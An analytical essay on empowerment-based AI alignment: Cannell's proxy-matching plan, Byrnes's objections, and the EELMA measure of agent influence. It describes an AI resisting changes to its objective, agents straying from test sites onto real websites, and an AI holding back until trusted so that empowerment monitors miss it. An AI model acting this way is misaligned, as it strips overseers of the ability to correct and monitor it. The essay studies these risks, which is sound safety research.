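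Cannell thinks an altruistic AI would probably support uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, and help to improve the copies, while a selfish one wouldn't, whatever it claimed. But an AI that could upload people would presumably already have a lot of power. Cannell would therefore also look inside the AI, for example by reading its inner monologue. He would test designs in simulated worlds before releasing any, although a method that produces helpful agents there could still fail in the real world.

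### From self-empowerment to other people's empowerment

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* sets out a plan for an AI that starts out selfish. "LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". An untrained AI has no model of other people, so it can't serve them. Self-empowerment and curiosity therefore drive its early learning. As it learns to predict people, it has to represent what they want, and Cannell thinks this takes almost no extra learning.

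The harder part is connecting that knowledge to the AI's objective. The network may have billions of connections, and designers can't know in advance which of them will represent other people's goals, or when. Cannell's proposed solution is correlation-guided proxy matching:

1. Designers build in a crude detector, the proxy, for the thing they want the AI to care about. It only has to respond to that thing more reliably than to anything else.
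2. The AI learns to predict its surroundings, and circuits for richer concepts form in its network.
3. The system compares the times when the detector responds with the times when each learned circuit is active, and picks the circuit with the closest match.
4. It connects that circuit to the part of the AI that scores plans. The circuit continues to improve, so the AI ends up caring about a much better version of the concept than the detector could recognise.

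Cannell guesses that brains work this way. Babies are born with a face detector that responds to little more than a simple smiley face, but it is enough to find the circuits that later recognise faces well. The match has to happen during a limited period, and unusual early experience can spoil it, as when a newly hatched bird imprints on a person instead of its mother.

AI designers could take a shortcut that evolution didn't have. They could train early agents, find the circuits that represent what others want, trim those circuits and install them as the detector in the next agent. In Cannell's version, these circuits would probably represent other agents' empowerment as an approximation of their goals.

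Finally, the AI has to change objectives. A simple version would score plans by

$$U=(1-w)\,E_{\text{self}}+w\,E_{\text{others}}$$

and raise $w$ from 0 to 1 during training. Cannell warns that if the change comes too early, the AI may learn poorly or have too rough a model of other people. If it comes too late, the result may be a powerful selfish agent.

The AI may also have a reason to prevent the change. Suppose it expects 10 bits for itself and 2 for others if $w$ stays where it is, and 4 for itself and 8 for others if developers raise $w$ to 1. At $w=0.25$, its current objective scores staying the same at 8 and changing at 5. It prefers to stay the same whenever $w$ is below 0.5. *Blog post review* (2022), an assessment of the plan on the Bayesian Investor blog, also predicts that an AI will resist if its developers wait too long. By the time the AI understands people well, it may also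 understand what its developers are about to do.

Cannell is encouraged that selfish children can grow into altruistic adults. But children can't choose to stop growing up, whereas an AI might be able to stop the equivalent change in itself. The review adds that evolution may have taken half a billion years to find the inborn nudges that make people altruistic, and that finding substitutes by trial and error could take a prohibitive amount of computing. Human altruism also includes a wish to look good. An AI that copied this wish might create beings that looked like empowered people but lacked something important that was hard to see from outside.

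### Byrnes's doubts

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, wrote the comments mentioned earlier about Monday and Tuesday and the pet turtle. Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) describes his plans as very similar to Cannell's. But he doesn't expect proxy matching to produce exactly the objective its designers intended. He thinks the designers should ask whether they want the objective they will actually get, instead of whether empowerment would be a good one.

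A small made-up example shows how the match could go wrong. Suppose a detector for people in difficulty responds in 20 moments out of 100, mostly to distressed faces. Two learned circuits are candidates:

| What the circuit represents | Active when the detector responds (of 20) | Active at other times (of 80) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can't get what she needs | 16 | 4 | 0.75 |
| She looks upset | 18 | 2 | 0.88 |

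The system would pick the second circuit, and the AI would try to stop people from looking upset. Byrnes said he would remain very concerned until someone showed him the exact proxy.

In Byrnes's other example, a person may find it unpleasant to learn that someone else is helpless. She can relieve the discomfort by helping him, by avoiding the thought of him, or by deciding that he isn't someone she needs to care about. Byrnes doesn't know how to make an AI with a similar drive reliably choose to help.

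How serious this risk is depends on what the AI scores. Suppose it loses a point for each step in which it thinks about a helpless person, and freeing her takes ten steps. It can avoid most of the loss by thinking about something else instead of freeing her. An AI that scores predicted futures by people's empowerment gains nothing by ignoring her, because she is still helpless in those futures.

The AI might still gain by no longer counting a person. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the AI tries to minimize a total. For two people with 1 bit and 3 bits of empowerment, leaving out the person with 1 bit reduces that total from 0.625 to 0.125. The formula takes the list of people as given, so the danger arises only if the AI learns the list for itself or can change it.

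Cannell answered that he hadn't claimed that proxy matching would make an AI want to empower humanity. He called it his "current best vague guess" about the brain, and pointed out that a selfish AI also has to connect its objective to a learned world model. That seems right, but an AI that can't find itself in its world model will plan badly, so its developers will probably notice, while an AI that identifies the wrong people could still plan very well, which would make the failure harder to notice.

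They also disagree about how much there is to copy. Byrnes guesses that human social instincts consist of about 30 separate innate reactions, and suspects that Cannell expects about 5. Byrnes thinks the existing neuroscience contains few of the answers he needs. Cannell doesn't regard the problem as solved either. He replied that much of the research project would be understanding these instincts, and testing and improving AI versions of them.

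Byrnes worries that even an AI that empowers the right people and measures empowerment correctly could sacrifice values that usually, but not always, go along with power. For example, if automated contracts coordinated people better than friendship does, an AI could introduce the contracts and remove people's feelings of trust, and people might be more empowered as a result. Cannell would give the AI learned short-term values, a tuned discount factor and a conservative idea of what counts as humanity. He accepts that without that conservative idea, an AI could absorb people into itself and then serve "humanity" by serving itself.

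Cannell also suggested an AI that maximises people's empowerment as of a fixed date, such as 2048, with an objective that ignores how they use it after that. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the problem of the AI never letting people spend their power. The AI would still have to hand that power over when the date came.

### Measuring an AI's own influence

Researchers can also use empowerment to watch for power-seeking. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures the influence of language models that carry out tasks step by step, for example by clicking through websites. Its method, EELMA, adapts the matching task that Myers and colleagues used to train an assistant, replacing the person's actions with the AI's. This adaptation came about a year after the original technique for measuring human influence, so the worry about a shared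 estimator is more than theoretical.

Text makes the measurement harder because the same state can be described in different ways, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". A program that counts distinct descriptions treats these as separate states. EELMA first uses a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. When Song and colleagues reworded the descriptions in two small games, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits in a grid and 0.13 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 bits for direct counting.

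Agents with more empowerment usually earned more reward. When the researchers stopped prompting an agent to reason before it acted, its empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle. They then tested four models on four websites from the WebArena benchmark. On three of the sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, an online shop, showed no clear relationship. The correlation across all the sites together was only 0.39.

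Song and colleagues ran the most direct test of a warning sign on a shop's administration site. They turned off the automatic login, so an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of its previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. Its actions scored 0.268 bits on average when it typed valid login details and −0.094 when it typed invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative score reflects error in the approximation.) The difference was clear for passwords but not for usernames (p = 0.32).

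A monitor could use a jump like this to detect that an agent has gained administrator rights, even if nobody had listed that action as dangerous. But the agent needed to log in to do its job, and a person would still have to decide whether the access was appropriate, because the score only shows that the agent gained it.

On a copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B had a fairly high empowerment score but did badly at its tasks. In 40% of its runs, it left the test site for outside websites, including the real Reddit, which Song and colleagues say inflated the score. This is a flaw in a measure of skill, but a safety monitor should react when an agent leaves its test environment.

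The measure can also give false alarms. In a test of retail customer service, the smaller Qwen models scored higher than the largest one because they made up invalid commands and got varied error messages back. All of them passed only 3% to 7% of the tasks.

Missed warnings are a more serious problem. EELMA measures effective empowerment, which depends on what the agent does, so an AI that holds back until people trust it would score low. The maximum empowerment it could achieve through any behavior would be a better guide to that danger, but Song and colleagues calculated this only for the small games. They also note that the measure doesn't capture indirect influence over what others believe and decide. A persuasive AI could gain a lot of power that way.

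### Would it happen anyway?

The main defence of this research is Cannell's argument that selfish AI needs the same techniques. If that is true, developers who only want capable AI will have their own reasons to develop those techniques.

This is a good argument for working on how an AI identifies people and models what they can do, because those developers have less reason to work on it. It is a weaker argument for building better exploration rewards or general estimators. If others will build them anyway, safety researchers add little by building them sooner, and doing so leaves less time to make sure the AI serves the right people.

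The risk of making AI more capable may be smaller than Cannell's account suggests, because leading AI systems have advanced by methods other than empowerment and curiosity. Language models learn mainly from human writing, and developers then train them on people's ratings and assigned tasks. In 2022 Cannell thought it unlikely that transformers, the type of network behind these models, would reach general human-level ability in their existing form. He expected that level of ability to require brain-like networks that feed results back into themselves as they run.

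Song and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can gain influence without an empowerment reward. They used no such reward, but stronger commercial models generally had more empowerment in the two games, as did larger models in the Qwen family. Companies reveal little about how they train their models, so curiosity rewards may have contributed. Those rewards could become more important if developers run short of useful human data or well-defined tasks. If ordinary training already makes agents more influential, holding back empowerment research won't prevent that.

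Few researchers seem to have said publicly whether work like this should be shared. Byrnes won't argue about which brain-like methods will succeed, because he thinks spreading the details could be dangerous. He calls the similarity between brain algorithms and current AI "slightly relevant for safety and extremely relevant for capabilities".

Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about how much difference a published idea makes. Cannell argues that ideas are easier to come by than hardware. He thinks developers currently lack the right algorithms, but expects them to find these once enough groups have the computing power. In that case, keeping one idea secret would gain little time. Byrnes points to belief propagation, a method of reasoning with probabilities that Judea Pearl published in 1982, and asks why nobody had published it decades earlier. He wouldn't be surprised if 10 or 20 years passed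 between the hardware becoming widely available and someone building general AI with it. If he is right, publishing a key idea could bring general AI forward by years.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could speed up the development of more capable agents, and that training an agent to maximise it could encourage unsafe exploration. They recommend using it alongside explicit safety checks and in isolated test environments. They have published their code, so a developer can use the same score either to monitor an agent or to reward it for gaining influence.
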